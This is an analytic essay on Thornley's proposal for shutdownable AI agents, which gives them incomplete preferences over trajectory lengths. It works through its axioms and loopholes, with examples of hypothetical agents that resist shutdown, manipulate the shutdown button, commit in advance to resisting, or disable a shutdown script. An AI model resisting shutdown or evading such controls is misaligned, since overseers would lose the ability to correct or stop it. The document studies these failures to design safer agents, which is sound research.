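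His reason does not apply to shutdown. An agent that shuts down early has still had a life, only a shorter one, so both sides of the comparison exist. The parallel shows that a serious theory can have the structure of POST, but it gives an agent no reason to have these preferences. A designer does not need such a reason, provided that training instills the preferences and the agent keeps them.

Lederman and colleagues give an argument against this structure in population ethics. Suppose A, B and C are possible people who would be equally well off. One lottery gives an even chance that all three exist or that only A exists. The other gives an even chance that A and B exist or that A and C exist. In both lotteries, A is certain to exist, and B and C each have a 50% chance. A principle they call Personal Good implies that the lotteries are equally good, and that slightly improving one person's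 prospects in one lottery would make it better than the other.

They combine this with Negative Dominance, which says that one lottery is better than another only if at least one of its outcomes is at least as good as some outcome of the other. The first lottery produces either three people or one, and the second always produces two. If populations of different sizes are never comparable, no outcome of one lottery is at least as good as any outcome of the other. Negative Dominance then implies that neither lottery is better, even after the slight improvement. So anyone who accepts both principles has to reject gaps of Bader's kind.

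The example has no direct counterpart for an agent's timesteps, because it relies on C existing without B, and an agent can't run for a third timestep without running for a second. If each timestep is as likely to occur in one lottery as in the other, the two lotteries must give the same probability to every trajectory length. They then contain trajectories of the same lengths, which an agent that satisfies POST can compare. This matters for the proposal because Thornley expects capable agents to satisfy Negative Dominance and uses it to extend POST from trajectories to lotteries.

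## What must be added to a gap before an agent leaves the button alone

POST determines an agent's preferences between single trajectories, but the agent's choices about the button are nearly always between lotteries, and POST leaves much about its preferences between lotteries undetermined.

Thornley gives the example of a misaligned agent that cares only about making paperclips and recognizes that people want to shut it down. If the agent allows shutdown, it makes one paperclip at the first timestep and probably shuts down at the second. If it resists, it makes no paperclip at the first timestep, but early shutdown becomes unlikely. If it is still running at the second timestep, it makes two paperclips then, whichever option it chose.

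| | Total if shut down at timestep 2 | Total if shut down at timestep 3 | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 (probability 0.9) | 3 (probability 0.1) | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 (probability 0.1) | 2 (probability 0.9) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximizes the expected number of paperclips resists, and an agent that satisfies POST can also resist. The agent from the previous section has one utility function for every real number *c*, which counts paperclips and adds *c* if the life is long. The function for *c* assigns 1.2 + 0.1*c* to Allow and 1.8 + 0.9*c* to Resist. Resist has the higher value when *c* is above −0.75 and Allow has the higher value when *c* is below −0.75, so the agent has a preferential gap between them. On the behavioral definition of preference, it will sometimes resist, so it is unsafe even though it is a counterexample to the Second Theorem without Completeness.

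Thornley therefore adds further conditions, in three steps:

1. POST, Negative Dominance, Acyclicity and Non-Arbitrariness together imply Preferences Only Between Same-Length Lotteries (POSL).
2. POSL and a principle against costly shifts (ILPACS) imply Neutrality.
3. Neutrality and Maximality imply that the agent never resists shutdown in any situation where resisting is costly (ReSIC).

These conditions come from the January 2026 version of the paper. The abstract of the July 2026 revision describes the same general route, from POST and "other conditions" to a stronger form of Neutrality.

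### From trajectories to lotteries

Two lotteries are same-length if they give positive probability to exactly the same trajectory lengths, even if the probabilities differ. Allow and Resist are same-length because under either one the agent might shut down at timestep 2 or at timestep 3. Thornley calls two lotteries part-shared-length if they share only some of their possible lengths, and different-length if they share none. **POSL** is the condition that the agent has preferences only between same-length lotteries.

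Thornley thinks engineers could train agents to satisfy POSL directly, with the method they would use for POST. He also derives POSL from POST, and this derivation requires showing that the agent has no preference between lotteries of the other two kinds.

The easy case is two lotteries with no trajectory lengths in common. Under **Negative Dominance**, an agent prefers one lottery to another only if it prefers some possible trajectory of the first to some possible trajectory of the second. POST rules out preferences between trajectories of different lengths, so the agent can't prefer either lottery.

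Part-shared-length lotteries are harder, because a preference between them can look reasonable. Suppose an agent ranks lives of equal length by how much money they make for its user. Lottery A gives $3 in a life of length 1 for certain. Lottery B gives $2 in a life of length 1 with probability 2/3, and $5 in a life of length 2 otherwise. A preference for A seems reasonable here, because the agent probably does better with A and never gets a life from A that it disprefers to the one it would have got from B.

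Thornley's answer is that such preferences would form a cycle. **Acyclicity** rules this out by requiring that the agent never prefer one lottery to a second, the second to a third, and so on back to the first. **Non-Arbitrariness**, a more unusual condition, applies to any agent that has a preference between at least one pair of part-shared-length lotteries. For each such agent, there must be some positive number ε such that the agent prefers option F to option G whenever F's trajectory is preferred to G's in states of the world with a total probability of at least 1 − ε, and dispreferred in none. The rationale is that such pairs are ideal candidates for a preference, so an agent with any preferences between part-shared-length lotteries should have these.

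In the simplest version of the proof, ε is more than a third and there are three equally likely states. Each cell of the table gives the money the agent makes and the length of its life.

| Option | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $3, length 1 | $3, length 1 | $3, length 1 |
| B | $2, length 1 | $2, length 1 | $5, length 2 |
| C | $1, length 1 | $4, length 2 | $4, length 2 |
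| D | $3, length 2 | $3, length 2 | $3, length 2 |
| E | $5, length 1 | $2, length 2 | $2, length 2 |
| F | $4, length 1 | $4, length 1 | $1, length 2 |

Each option beats the one below it in two of the three states, and in the remaining state the lengths differ, so the agent has no preference there. F beats A in the same way. An agent that satisfies Non-Arbitrariness and has any preference between part-shared-length lotteries must therefore prefer A to B, B to C, and so on, and also F to A, which violates Acyclicity. Larger tables give the same result for smaller values of ε.

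The table also rules out comparing two lotteries only on the lengths they share, which a designer might find natural. A is better than B at length 1, B is better than C at both lengths, C is better than D at length 2, and the comparisons again form a cycle.

### Refusing to pay for a shift in probability

The agent with a utility function for every *c* satisfies POSL and still sometimes resists, so POSL alone doesn't rule out resistance. The second step adds a premise called **If Lack of Preference, Against Costly Shifts** (ILPACS). Roughly, an agent that lacks a preference between some outcomes disprefers giving something up to make one of them more likely and another less likely.

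Thornley imagines an ice cream shop that gives away a flavor chosen by spinning a wheel. You lack a preference between any two flavors on the wheel. For a dollar, the server offers to bias the spin toward a flavor you choose. Thornley expects you to refuse every time, whether you are indifferent between the flavors or have gaps between them.

The exact condition concerns two mixtures of lotteries, X and Y. X yields one of the lotteries X₁ to Xₙ, and the agent lacks a preference between any two of these. Y yields one of the lotteries Y₁ to Yₙ. Each lottery's probability is strictly between 0 and 1, and the probabilities in X can differ from those in Y. If the agent weakly prefers each Xᵢ to the matching Yᵢ, and strictly prefers at least one Xᵢ to its match, then it prefers X to Y.

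**Neutrality** is the special case in which the parts correspond to trajectory lengths. Suppose X and Y are same-length lotteries, and a neutral agent weakly prefers X to Y conditional on every possible length and strictly prefers it conditional on at least one. The agent then always chooses X over Y. To prove this from POSL and ILPACS, we divide each lottery by trajectory length, so that X₁ is what X gives at the shortest possible length, X₂ is what it gives at the next, and so on. Any two parts of X differ in length, so by POSL the agent lacks a preference between them. The other requirements of ILPACS hold by assumption, so the agent prefers X.

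Allow and Resist fit this pattern. If shutdown comes at timestep 2, Allow gives one paperclip and Resist gives none. If it comes at timestep 3, Allow gives three and Resist gives two. A neutral agent therefore always allows shutdown, even though it expects to make fewer paperclips. Higher stakes don't change this. If the second timestep were worth a million paperclips, Resist would give an expected 900,000 and Allow only about 100,000, but Allow would still give one more paperclip than Resist at each shutdown time. This result requires global gaps, because an agent with only local gaps could prefer Resist at such stakes.

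ILPACS does not follow from having gaps. The agent with a function for every *c* prefers each part of Allow to the matching part of Resist but still has a gap between the two lotteries. It is also standard to represent incomplete preferences by a set of utility functions. Adding ILPACS departs from the standard theory, and neutral agents do violate that theory's Independence axiom. The arguments for ILPACS therefore matter, and Thornley gives two besides the intuition about the wheel.

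An agent might be expected not to pay to shift probability between outcomes if it has no preference between them. One reason is that paying looks incoherent. Suppose that on Mondays you can either pick a flavor or spin a wheel that picks one at random, and on Tuesdays you have to spin but can pay to bias the wheel. Someone who is willing to spin on Monday and to pay on Tuesday seems to prefer some flavors to others on Tuesday but not on Monday. Such a person might also pay a dollar to tilt the wheel toward mint and another to tilt it back, ending up with the original odds and two dollars less. This is a fairly strong argument against agents that pay at random, but a weaker one against an agent that remembers what it has paid for and doesn't reverse it.

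The other argument is that training will instill ILPACS anyway. Thornley imagines a coffee-fetching agent that chooses at random between two identical cups. Bribing the barista to hand over the right-hand cup would waste the user's money, so training will discourage it. In general, if a trained agent chooses at random between two things, its user probably has no preference between them and wouldn't want it to pay to get one rather than the other.

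That generalization is doubtful for trajectory lengths. A POST-agent chooses at random between short and long trajectories because engineers rewarded it for doing so, and its user may care very much whether it runs long enough to finish the job. Ordinary training on tasks might then reward an agent for giving up a little to avoid interruption. Engineers would have to check for ILPACS in choices about shutdown, and perhaps train it there, instead of assuming that it will carry over from choices about coffee cups.

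Thornley reports another derivation, from unpublished work by Sami Petersen. It groups each trajectory with all those the agent can compare it to. If the agent weakly prefers X to Y within every group, and strictly prefers X within at least one, Petersen's condition requires the agent to prefer X overall. Under POST, these groups are essentially the trajectory lengths, so Neutrality follows. This derivation is shorter, but the agent with a function for every *c* violates Petersen's condition too, so a designer would still have to give a reason for expecting the condition to hold.

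### The tax-dodger's argument

Choosing the option that is better at every length looks like a well-known mistake. Thorstad compares it to a bad argument for not paying taxes. You will either go to jail for nonpayment or you won't, and either way you'd be better off having kept your money, so you shouldn't pay. The argument fails because paying makes jail less likely. Thorstad argues that a neutral agent similarly does as well as it can for each length its life might have and ignores that it could live longer and achieve more.

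Thornley discusses a similar case from the philosopher James Joyce. A shady character asks for $10 to protect your parked car. Whether or not you return to a smashed windshield, you'd rather not have paid, but you should pay, because paying makes a smashed windshield much less likely. Thornley points out that this verdict depends on your preferring to pay and have an intact windshield than to keep the $10 and have a smashed one. The paperclip agent lacks the corresponding preference for (0, 2, shutdown) over (1, shutdown), because the two have different lengths.

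The reply answers the charge that the agent is making a mistake by its own standards. The tax-dodger goes wrong because they would rather be poorer and free than richer and in jail, whereas a POST-agent has no such preference for a longer life over a shorter one. But the reply only removes a reason against choosing Allow. It doesn't supply a reason to choose Allow every time, since the agent with a function for every *c* also lacks that preference and sometimes resists. That reason has to come from ILPACS or something like it.

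Thorstad also objects that people often want their agents to prefer longer lives, because an agent that runs for longer can do more good. He is objecting to giving agents incomplete preferences, not to how those agents reason, and his objection bears on whether they can be useful.

His example comes from a discussion of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026), which trains agents with a reward function that penalizes them for repeatedly choosing trajectories of the same length. The paper also uses the word "Neutrality", but for a score that is highest when an agent is equally likely to end up with each available length. An agent could get a perfect score when it knows how long each option will last and still sometimes give something up to change the odds of each length when it doesn't know. A high score is therefore evidence for POST but not, on its own, for Neutrality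 in Thornley's sense.

### From Neutrality to no resistance

Neutrality governs choices between two options, but real situations offer many. **Maximality**, which resembles a condition of Amartya Sen's, extends Neutrality to these larger sets of options. Under Maximality, the agent never chooses a lottery if it prefers another available one, and it chooses stochastically among all the lotteries that remain.

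The last premise is about the situation and not only the agent. **Resisting Shutdown is Costly**, or ReSIC, is true in a situation if every available way of resisting has an alternative that

- allows shutdown,
- gives positive probability to the same trajectory lengths, and
- is at least as good by the agent's lights at every one of those lengths, and better at one or more.

Where ReSIC is true, for every way of resisting shutdown, some way of allowing it is at least as good at every length and better at one. Neutrality implies that the agent prefers this way of allowing shutdown. Maximality then implies that the agent never chooses to resist, whatever other options are available. The same reasoning shows that the agent never seeks shutdown where seeking it is costly.

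Thornley thinks ReSIC is true in almost all situations. Resisting always takes some time, energy or computing power, which the agent could nearly always have used for something it values. In the Third Theorem, a large enough gain from shutting down later or earlier could outweigh this loss. A neutral agent sees no such gain, so even the smallest loss is enough for it not to resist.

For the same reason, training an agent to dislike manipulation still has some value. Thornley notes that even a weak and patchy aversion gives the agent some reason not to resist, which is enough to make a neutral agent leave the button alone. People could strengthen that reason by promising to stop trading with any agent they catch resisting. An aversion that is too narrow remains a problem, because it gives the agent no reason to avoid methods of manipulation that it doesn't cover.

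### What an agent does when it has no preference

Only the first part of Maximality matters for the proof. Where ReSIC is true, the agent could choose among its remaining options by any method and still wouldn't resist. The method matters when resisting isn't costly, as in the shutdown-influencing states of the First Theorem. Prevent, Leave and Cause are then equally good at each length and Neutrality rules out none of them, so an agent that follows Maximality picks one at random.

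Suppose a chatbot can finish a sentence in two ways that are equally good for its task, one of which leaves the user a little more reluctant to press the button. If the chatbot chooses at random, it at least doesn't consistently favor either one. With press probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 for the three actions, choosing each with equal probability keeps the average at 0.5. But the agent will still sometimes choose Prevent, and the effects won't cancel out if a conversation offers ten ways to reassure the user and only one way to alarm them. Thornley's answer, in an earlier post, is that people can ensure manipulation always leaves the agent at least slightly worse off. That seems harder to guarantee for a choice of words than for an attack on a server.

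Another possible rule is that the agent keeps the status quo unless it prefers something else. If the status quo is a working button under human control, this does better than random choice, because the agent leaves the button alone even when manipulating it takes no resources. But the result depends on what counts as the status quo. An agent halfway through a task might treat continuing to run as the status quo, and the rule would then favor resisting shutdown. If an accident has already disabled the button, the rule favors leaving it disabled. Such an agent is also harder to test, because its choices are never random. To find out whether it had a preference between two options, engineers would have to offer it both options twice, with a different one as the status quo each time.

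A rule that looks more cautious gives each option the lowest score that any of the agent's utility functions assigns it, then picks the option with the highest score. In the earlier example with two utility functions, Leave scores 3.5 and both kinds of manipulation score 2.3, so the agent leaves the button alone. But this result depends on the example's numbers. If people would press the button with probability 0.9 under Leave and 0.5 under Prevent, Leave would score 2.3 and Prevent 3.5, and the agent would choose Prevent. The rule also gives every option a single score, which makes the agent's choices complete, so the theorems apply again.

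### Certainty about shutdown

Neutrality applies only to same-length lotteries, and an agent that is certain about the effect of its actions may not face any. If it is sure that Prevent will work, the probability *f* of a press is zero, so Prevent can lead only to a long life, while Leave can lead to a short or long one. By POSL, the agent has no preference between the two options, and by Maximality it chooses at random, however much it must give up to choose Prevent. In the paperclip example, the agent always allows shutdown if it gives Resist a one-in-a-billion chance of failing, but sometimes resists if it gives Resist no chance of failing. The same problem arises if the agent is certain that people will shut it down unless it resists.

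Thornley replies that competent agents never assign probability zero to a trajectory length under one action and a positive probability under another. An agent that updates on evidence in the standard way, by conditioning, can never raise a probability from zero. In Thornley's example, it would still believe a length was impossible even if the voice of God announced that its trajectory would have that length. It would also accept absurd bets, such as losing the farm if its trajectory had that length and gaining nothing otherwise.

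These are good reasons for an ideal agent to avoid zero probabilities, but a trained system could be very capable and still treat a one-in-a-billion chance as no chance at all, because its arithmetic rounds the number to zero or because ignoring remote possibilities saved effort in training. Hardly anyone would offer it the bets it would lose by doing this. The training method for POST also carries some risk. Engineers would have the agent choose between options whose possible lengths don't overlap, and an agent that has learned to choose at random in those cases may do so again when it has checked its work and is sure it has disabled the button.

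A designer could partly close this loophole by changing the rule for part-shared-length lotteries. If the agent compared them on the lengths they share, it would prefer Leave to a costly Prevent, since Leave is better at the one length they have in common, but this rule leads to the cycle from A to F and back. Under a weaker rule, the agent prefers X to Y only when X allows every length that Y allows and is better at each of those. This avoids the cycle, because the agent prefers C to D and F to A, but not A to B or D to E. The agent would reliably leave the button alone when it was certain that preventing or causing a press would work. It would still choose at random if it was certain of being shut down unless it resisted, because resisting would then allow more lengths. The agent also violates Non-Arbitrariness, so anyone who finds the weaker rule sensible has a reason to doubt that condition.

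### When resisting is not costly

Thornley discusses two kinds of situation in which ReSIC is false. In one, the agent resists by accident. A neutral agent that cares only about paperclips builds a factory in the most convenient place, which happens to be on top of its only shutdown button. The agent used no resources to resist, so no alternative is better at any length. Thornley proposes having several ways to shut the agent down, so that it is very unlikely to block them all by chance.

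Extra shutdown buttons work if a useful action blocks a button only by coincidence. They help less when the action inherently makes shutdown harder, because it can weaken many buttons at once. For example, an agent that spreads its work over many servers may finish sooner and lose less when one fails, but it also becomes harder to turn off.

A neutral agent might also build other agents to help with its work, and those might resist shutdown. Thornley replies that the easiest way for an agent to get helpers is to copy itself, and its copies would be neutral too. To make capable helpers that weren't neutral, it would probably have to train them, and people could watch for training more easily than for every form of resistance.

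The other kind of situation arises when the agent treats the length of its life as evidence. In a modified version of the paperclip example, an agent that resists and survives expects to make ten paperclips instead of two at the second timestep, because its success would show that it is powerful. Allow is still better if shutdown comes at timestep 2 (one paperclip to none), but resisting is better if it comes at timestep 3 (ten to three). Neutrality no longer favors either option, and the stronger condition Neutrality+ would typically favor resisting.

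Thornley expects such cases to cause little trouble. Surviving after allowing shutdown would also be good news, since it would suggest that people are willing to let the agent continue, and the agent is probably less sure of that than of its own power. Both effects should fade as the agent learns more about itself and people. And if surviving is evidence that the agent is powerful, surviving after almost no effort is stronger evidence. Suppose a token effort raises the chance of survival only from 0.1 to 0.1001, but leads the agent to expect eleven paperclips if it survives. By Neutrality, it prefers this to the serious attempt with a 0.9 chance of success and ten paperclips. It might still resist, but so feebly that it would almost certainly fail.

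The last argument holds only if low-effort resistance is ineffective. A neutral agent looks for the attempt that takes the least effort, and for software that attempt can still be likely to succeed. For example, a single command that disables a shutdown script takes little effort and is effective. Thornley adds that the attempt requiring the least effort will usually be overt, because hiding takes effort, so people can notice it and step in. This offers some protection, but less when the attempt takes one command than when it takes time. A related drawback of Neutrality is that the agent may commit in advance to resisting if it gets good news.

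ReSIC can also fail when the agent must give something up to allow shutdown. Suppose the button's battery is running down and the agent could replace it by giving up one paperclip. Replacing it makes an early shutdown more likely and leaves the agent with one fewer paperclip at every trajectory length, so a neutral agent reliably lets the battery die. The agent hasn't tried to prevent a press, and it meets Thornley's second requirement, but Soares and colleagues wanted corrigible agents to repair broken safety measures.

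Much the same applies when the agent has to shut itself down. Thornley's button sends a signal that turns the agent off, but the models that Biyani and colleagues tested had to act on a request to stop. Ignoring a request takes no resources away from the task, so a neutral agent needs either a shutdown mechanism that works without its cooperation or a separately trained habit of obeying requests.

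## Which axioms of expected utility the design keeps, weakens and drops

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent maximizes expected utility if its preferences over lotteries satisfy four axioms: Completeness, Transitivity, Independence and Continuity. **Continuity** is the only one not yet introduced. It requires that if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then it prefers some mixture of X and Z to Y, and prefers Y to some other mixture of X and Z. Roughly, this means that no option is infinitely better or worse than another.

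In the 2025 paper, Thornley assumes all four axioms for lotteries whose trajectories all have the same length, so for each length an ordinary utility function describes the agent's preferences. This doesn't conflict with POST, which only rules out preferences between trajectories of different lengths. The difficulty is combining these functions into a rule for lotteries that involve several lengths.

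### Adding up utilities length by length

Under the rule **Neutrality+**, a lottery's total is the sum of its expected utilities given each length of life it allows the agent. Between two same-length lotteries, the agent always chooses the one with the higher total.

In the paperclip example, allowing shutdown gave one paperclip in a short life and three in a long one, for a total of four. Resisting gave none in a short life and two in a long one, for a total of two. The calculation does not use the probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 that led an expected utility maximizer to resist.

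Thornley calls agents that satisfy this condition neutral+ agents. They act like expected utility maximizers that are certain they cannot change how likely each length is. They don't have to believe this, so their beliefs about shutdown can be accurate. Thornley counts this as an advantage over designs that give an agent a false belief, such as that shutdown is impossible, because such an agent might discover the truth.

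Before we can add utilities from different lengths, we have to put them on a common scale. A utility function's zero and unit are both arbitrary. The zero makes no difference, because adding 1,000 to the utility of every long life adds 1,000 to the totals of both options being compared. A bonus for running longer, which could make an expected utility maximizer resist shutdown, therefore has no effect on a neutral+ agent. But the unit matters, because it determines how a gain at one length trades off against a gain at another.

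To fix the units, Thornley uses a condition inspired by the philosopher Frank Ramsey, the **Ramsey Yardstick**. Consider an agent that earns money for its user, and two lotteries that each give a short life and a long life a 50% chance:

- **Early** gives $1 if the life is short and nothing if it is long.
- **Late** gives nothing if the life is short and $1 if it is long.

If the agent is indifferent between Early and Late, an extra dollar is worth the same at both lengths. In general, a utility difference at one length equals a utility difference at another exactly when the agent is indifferent between two lotteries built in this way.

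Engineers can choose the exchange rate by training the agent to be indifferent between a pair of lotteries. They first train it to choose randomly between Early and Late. The agent could still have a preferential gap between the two, so they also train it to choose Early every time when they raise Early's prize to $2, and do the same for other improvements and worsenings. Thornley proves that, given his other conditions, calibrating one pair of lotteries determines every trade-off of this kind between those two lengths.

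The exchange rate also determines which lengths the agent plans for. If an extra dollar in a short life counts for as much as 50 cents in a long one, the agent acts as if short lives were half as likely as long ones. Neutrality+ covers lotteries with finitely many possible lengths, though Thornley says a careful choice of scales can extend it to infinitely many.

### From Neutrality to Neutrality+

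Neutrality alone leaves many choices open. Suppose option X yields no facts in a short life and six in a long one, while option Y yields two facts in either. Neither option is at least as good at both lengths, so Neutrality does not apply. Neutrality+ favors X, by 6 to 4. Thornley's proof works as follows for this case:

1. Let A be a slightly worse version of X that yields no facts in a short life and five in a long one, with each length equally likely. By Neutrality, the agent prefers X to A.
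2. Let B be the lottery we get from A by moving 2.5 facts from the long life to the short one, so that it yields an average of 2.5 at each length. By the Ramsey Yardstick, the agent is indifferent between A and B.
3. B is better than Y at both lengths. By Neutrality, the agent prefers B to Y.
4. By Transitivity, the agent prefers X to Y.

With more than two lengths, the proof moves utility between two lengths at a time and leaves the rest of the lottery unchanged. This works only if an agent that is indifferent to a change in one part of a lottery is also indifferent to that change in the whole. A restricted form of Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries, or **IBIL**, guarantees this. Under this condition, if each length has the same probability in X as in Y, the agent is indifferent between X and Y if and only if it is indifferent between the mixtures *p*X + (1 − *p*)Z and *p*Y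 + (1 − *p*)Z.

### The axioms compared

The simplest neutral+ agent weakly prefers X to Y exactly when X and Y are lotteries of the same length and X's total is at least as high as Y's. We can check each axiom against this agent. The last two rows of the table are the conditions from the First Theorem that limit how an agent treats mixtures.

| Condition | Lotteries with only one length | Same-length lotteries | All lotteries |
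|---|---|---|---|
| Option Set Independence | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Transitivity | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Completeness | Holds | Holds | Fails |
| Continuity | Holds | Holds | Holds as defined above; a stronger form fails |
| Independence | Holds | Fails | Fails |
| Better Chances | Holds | Fails | Fails |
| Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries | Holds | Fails | Fails |

Option Set Independence holds because a lottery's total doesn't depend on which other lotteries are available. Transitivity holds because the totals are real numbers, and because if X allows the same lengths as Y, and Y the same as Z, then X allows the same lengths as Z. Thorstad lists Lara Buchak among those who challenge Independence and Larry Temkin among those who challenge Transitivity. The design needs Transitivity, though, because the proof above uses it to connect its steps.

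The design keeps Continuity because the agent has preferences only between same-length lotteries, and their totals change smoothly as we adjust the mixture. A stronger form of the axiom also requires any weak preference that holds as a probability approaches zero to hold at zero. The agent violates this form because it prefers Allow to Resist when Resist has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing, but has no such preference when the chance is zero. The loophole for agents that are certain about shutdown is therefore a failure of this stronger form of Continuity as well as of Completeness.

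### Independence and good news

Thornley shows with a small example that neutral agents violate Independence. The amounts are dollars earned for the user.

- **X:** $1 in a short life (probability 0.8), or $6 in a long one (probability 0.2).
- **Y:** $1 in a short life (probability 0.2), or $5 in a long one (probability 0.8).
- **Z:** $1 in a long life, for certain.

If an agent prefers X to Y, Independence requires it to also prefer an even mixture of X and Z to an even mixture of Y and Z. The table gives the average earnings at each length.

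| Lottery | Short life | Long life |
|---|---|---|
| X | $1 | $6 |
| Y | $1 | $5 |
| Even mixture of X and Z | $1 | $1.83 |
| Even mixture of Y and Z | $1 | $2.78 |

By Neutrality, the agent prefers X to Y but prefers the mixture of Y and Z to the mixture of X and Z. Z adds many poor long lives to both mixtures. Y adds four times as many good long lives as X, so it raises the average more.

We can read the example as a choice about shutdown. A coin toss brings either good news or bad news, and bad news leads to Z. After good news, the agent can allow shutdown, which gives X, or give up a dollar of its long-life earnings to make shutdown less likely, which gives Y. If the agent waits for the news, it allows shutdown. But if it can commit before the toss, it commits to resisting shutdown after good news.

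The agent does this to improve how well things go on average in long lives, not because it values a long life more than a short one. It can raise that average by making sure that more long lives follow good news. This is another form of managing the news, which Soares and colleagues found in agents that receive compensation for shutdown.

Thornley gives a fuller case in which the agent can build a robot that will resist shutdown on its behalf if a coin lands in the agent's favor. The robot raises average earnings in the longer life from $2.50 to $3.33 and leaves those in the shorter life at $2. A neutral+ agent builds the robot if it is free but not if it costs $1. From these figures we can calculate that the agent will pay up to about 42 cents, because the robot raises the sum of the two averages by 83 cents and its price reduces both. A neutral+ agent will therefore pay a small cost to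 shift probability between lengths if the shift improves the average at one of them.

Thornley expects little trouble from this in practice, partly because the agent would need the ability and resources to bind itself in advance. But software may be able to commit itself with just a script that runs later. His point about secrecy is stronger. In one of his cases, the agent builds the robot openly to save 50 cents, even though this makes immediate shutdown 99% likely. He also expects that an agent with a secret way to commit itself that takes few resources would mostly commit to shutting down immediately after all but the best news. Such an agent would be fairly safe but not very useful, because it would shut down after ordinary news.

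### Two conditions from the First Theorem

Neutral+ agents violate Better Chances, the condition in Thornley's First Theorem that an agent prefers a higher chance of whatever it prefers. We can show this with two lotteries over short and long lives.

- **X:** utility 10 in a short life (probability 0.01), or 0 in a long one (probability 0.99).
- **Y:** utility 0 in a short life (probability 0.5), or 9 in a long one (probability 0.5).

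| Lottery | Short life | Long life | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Y | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Even mixture of X and Y | 0.20 | 3.02 | 3.22 |

The agent prefers X to Y, so by Better Chances it should prefer a 50-50 mixture of X and Y to Y alone. Instead, it prefers Y by a wide margin. X gets its high total from a short life that it almost never produces. Only about one in 51 of the mixture's short lives comes from X, so X's value of 10 for short lives falls to 0.20 in the mixture. X also adds many worthless long lives, which lower Y's value of 9 for long lives to 3.02.

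A drawback of the design is that the agent would choose X over Y in a direct choice, yet would give something up to stop someone from replacing Y with a coin toss between X and Y.

The violation does not help keep the agent from manipulating its shutdown button. In a shutdown-influencing state, pressing the button shuts the agent down immediately, and otherwise the agent runs for longer, so the pressed and unpressed lotteries have no trajectory lengths in common. Mixing them in different proportions changes the probability of each length but not what happens given that length. The agent therefore has no preference between the two lotteries or between the mixtures, as Better Chances requires. The First Theorem does not imply manipulation here because it requires a preference between the pressed and unpressed outcomes, which POSL rules out.

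Better Chances also holds when X and Y give each length the same probability. The total of a mixture is then the weighted average of the totals of X and Y, so giving the better lottery more weight always improves the mixture.

The First Theorem's indifference condition fails for a similar reason. Let V give $2 in a short life (probability 0.9) or nothing in a long one (probability 0.1). Let W give nothing in a short life (probability 0.1) or $2 in a long one (probability 0.9). Both have a total of 2, so the agent is indifferent between them. If it is also indifferent to moving probability between them, every mixture of V and W should be equally good. But a mixture with 90% V has a total of 2.98, and an even mixture has 3.6.

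V and W give the lengths different probabilities, so changing the mixture changes how much V and W each contribute to the average at each length. IBIL excludes this case by requiring X to give each length the same probability as Y does.

However, IBIL as worded in the January 2026 version of the paper is still too strong, because it puts no limit on Z. Let X give utility 1 in a short life and 0 in a long one, and let Y give 0 in a short life and 1 in a long one, with each length equally likely. The agent is indifferent between X and Y by the Ramsey Yardstick. Now let Z be a short life with utility 0, mixed evenly with each of them. The mixture with X has a total of 1/3, because Z lowers the expected utility given a short life from 1 to 1/3. The mixture with Y has a total of 1, because Z doesn't change the expected utility given a long life. IBIL requires the agent to be indifferent between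 the mixtures, but Neutrality+ requires it to prefer the mixture with Y.

No agent can therefore satisfy all of Thornley's premises exactly as he words them. But his proofs only use a Z that shares no lengths with X and Y, or one that gives each length the same probability as they do. If we restrict IBIL to those two cases, the proofs still work and neutral+ agents satisfy the restricted version.

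The simplest neutral+ agent also violates ILPACS with the lotteries V and W. ILPACS is the principle that an agent won't pay to shift probability between outcomes if it has no preference between them. The agent has no preference between V and W, but it would pay 30 cents to move from the mixture with 90% V to the even mixture, and would still have a total of 3 after paying.

Thornley's derivation of Neutrality applies ILPACS only to outcomes that all differ in length, and this restricted version of ILPACS is consistent with Neutrality+. But he defended ILPACS as a general mark of competence. If the finished agent violates the general principle, we have less reason to expect competent agents to satisfy the restricted one without special training.

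### Completeness returns in deployment

Neutrality+ makes the agent's preferences complete over same-length lotteries with finitely many lengths, because each of these lotteries has a total and we can compare any two totals. If Thornley is right that competent agents never rule out a length under one action but not another, every choice they face in deployment is between same-length lotteries, so a neutral+ agent has no preferential gaps between its options there. He now regrets calling the design the Incomplete Preferences Proposal, and says the agents' preferences are complete in deployment.

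On this account, engineers create the gaps in the agent's preferences during training by offering it choices between lives of different lengths. Those gaps then make the agent ignore the probability of each length when it later chooses between lotteries.

The theorems might seem to apply again if an agent has complete preferences. We can test this with the fact-discovering agent in a shutdown-influencing state, where it expects to discover two facts if someone presses the button and five if nobody does.

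| Action | Chance of a press | Expected facts | Total if manipulation is free | Total if manipulation costs 0.01 facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent | 0.1 | 4.7 | 7 | 6.98 |
| Leave | 0.5 | 3.5 | 7 | 7 |
| Cause | 0.9 | 2.3 | 7 | 6.98 |

An expected utility maximizer chooses Prevent. A neutral+ agent is indifferent among the three actions if manipulation uses no resources, and it chooses Leave if manipulation uses any.

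Neutrality+ settles only choices between unequal totals, so it doesn't by itself make the agent indifferent when Prevent leaves the total unchanged. An agent could satisfy Neutrality+ and still break ties in favor of a longer life, and so choose Prevent in every such case. Better Chances rules this out, because an agent with no preference between the pressed and unpressed lotteries can't have one between mixtures of them. In a footnote, Thornley appeals to "a natural generalization of Better Chances" for this step. Neutral+ agents violate Better Chances in general, so the generalization must not cover every pair of lotteries, but a version limited to lotteries with no lengths in common is enough.

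The Second Theorem does apply to the agent's choices among same-length lotteries. The agent is exactly indifferent between Leave and free manipulation, so it would choose Prevent if Prevent yielded even 0.01 extra facts at each length. Its indifference is still fragile, but now an action can gain an advantage only by doing better at some particular length. When the original agent learned of a new archive that it could search if it kept running, it gained a reason to prevent a press. If the archive raises the number of facts in a long life from five to eight, a neutral+ agent's totals for all three actions rise from 7 to 10, so it remains indifferent.

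The key comparison in the Third Theorem is between a certain short life and a certain long one, which the agent still can't compare because their lengths differ. But it can compare lotteries that make one length almost certain, and something like the theorem's conclusion holds for them.

Suppose the agent can discover five facts at the first timestep and, if it is still running, five more at the second. If it invests, it discovers three facts at the first timestep and ten more at the second. Adding the total for early shutdown to the total for running through both timesteps gives 5 + 10 = 15 without investing and 3 + 13 = 16 with it. If investing also made early shutdown very unlikely, the agent would give up two early facts and almost certainly run for both timesteps, which looks like a sacrifice made to avoid shutdown.

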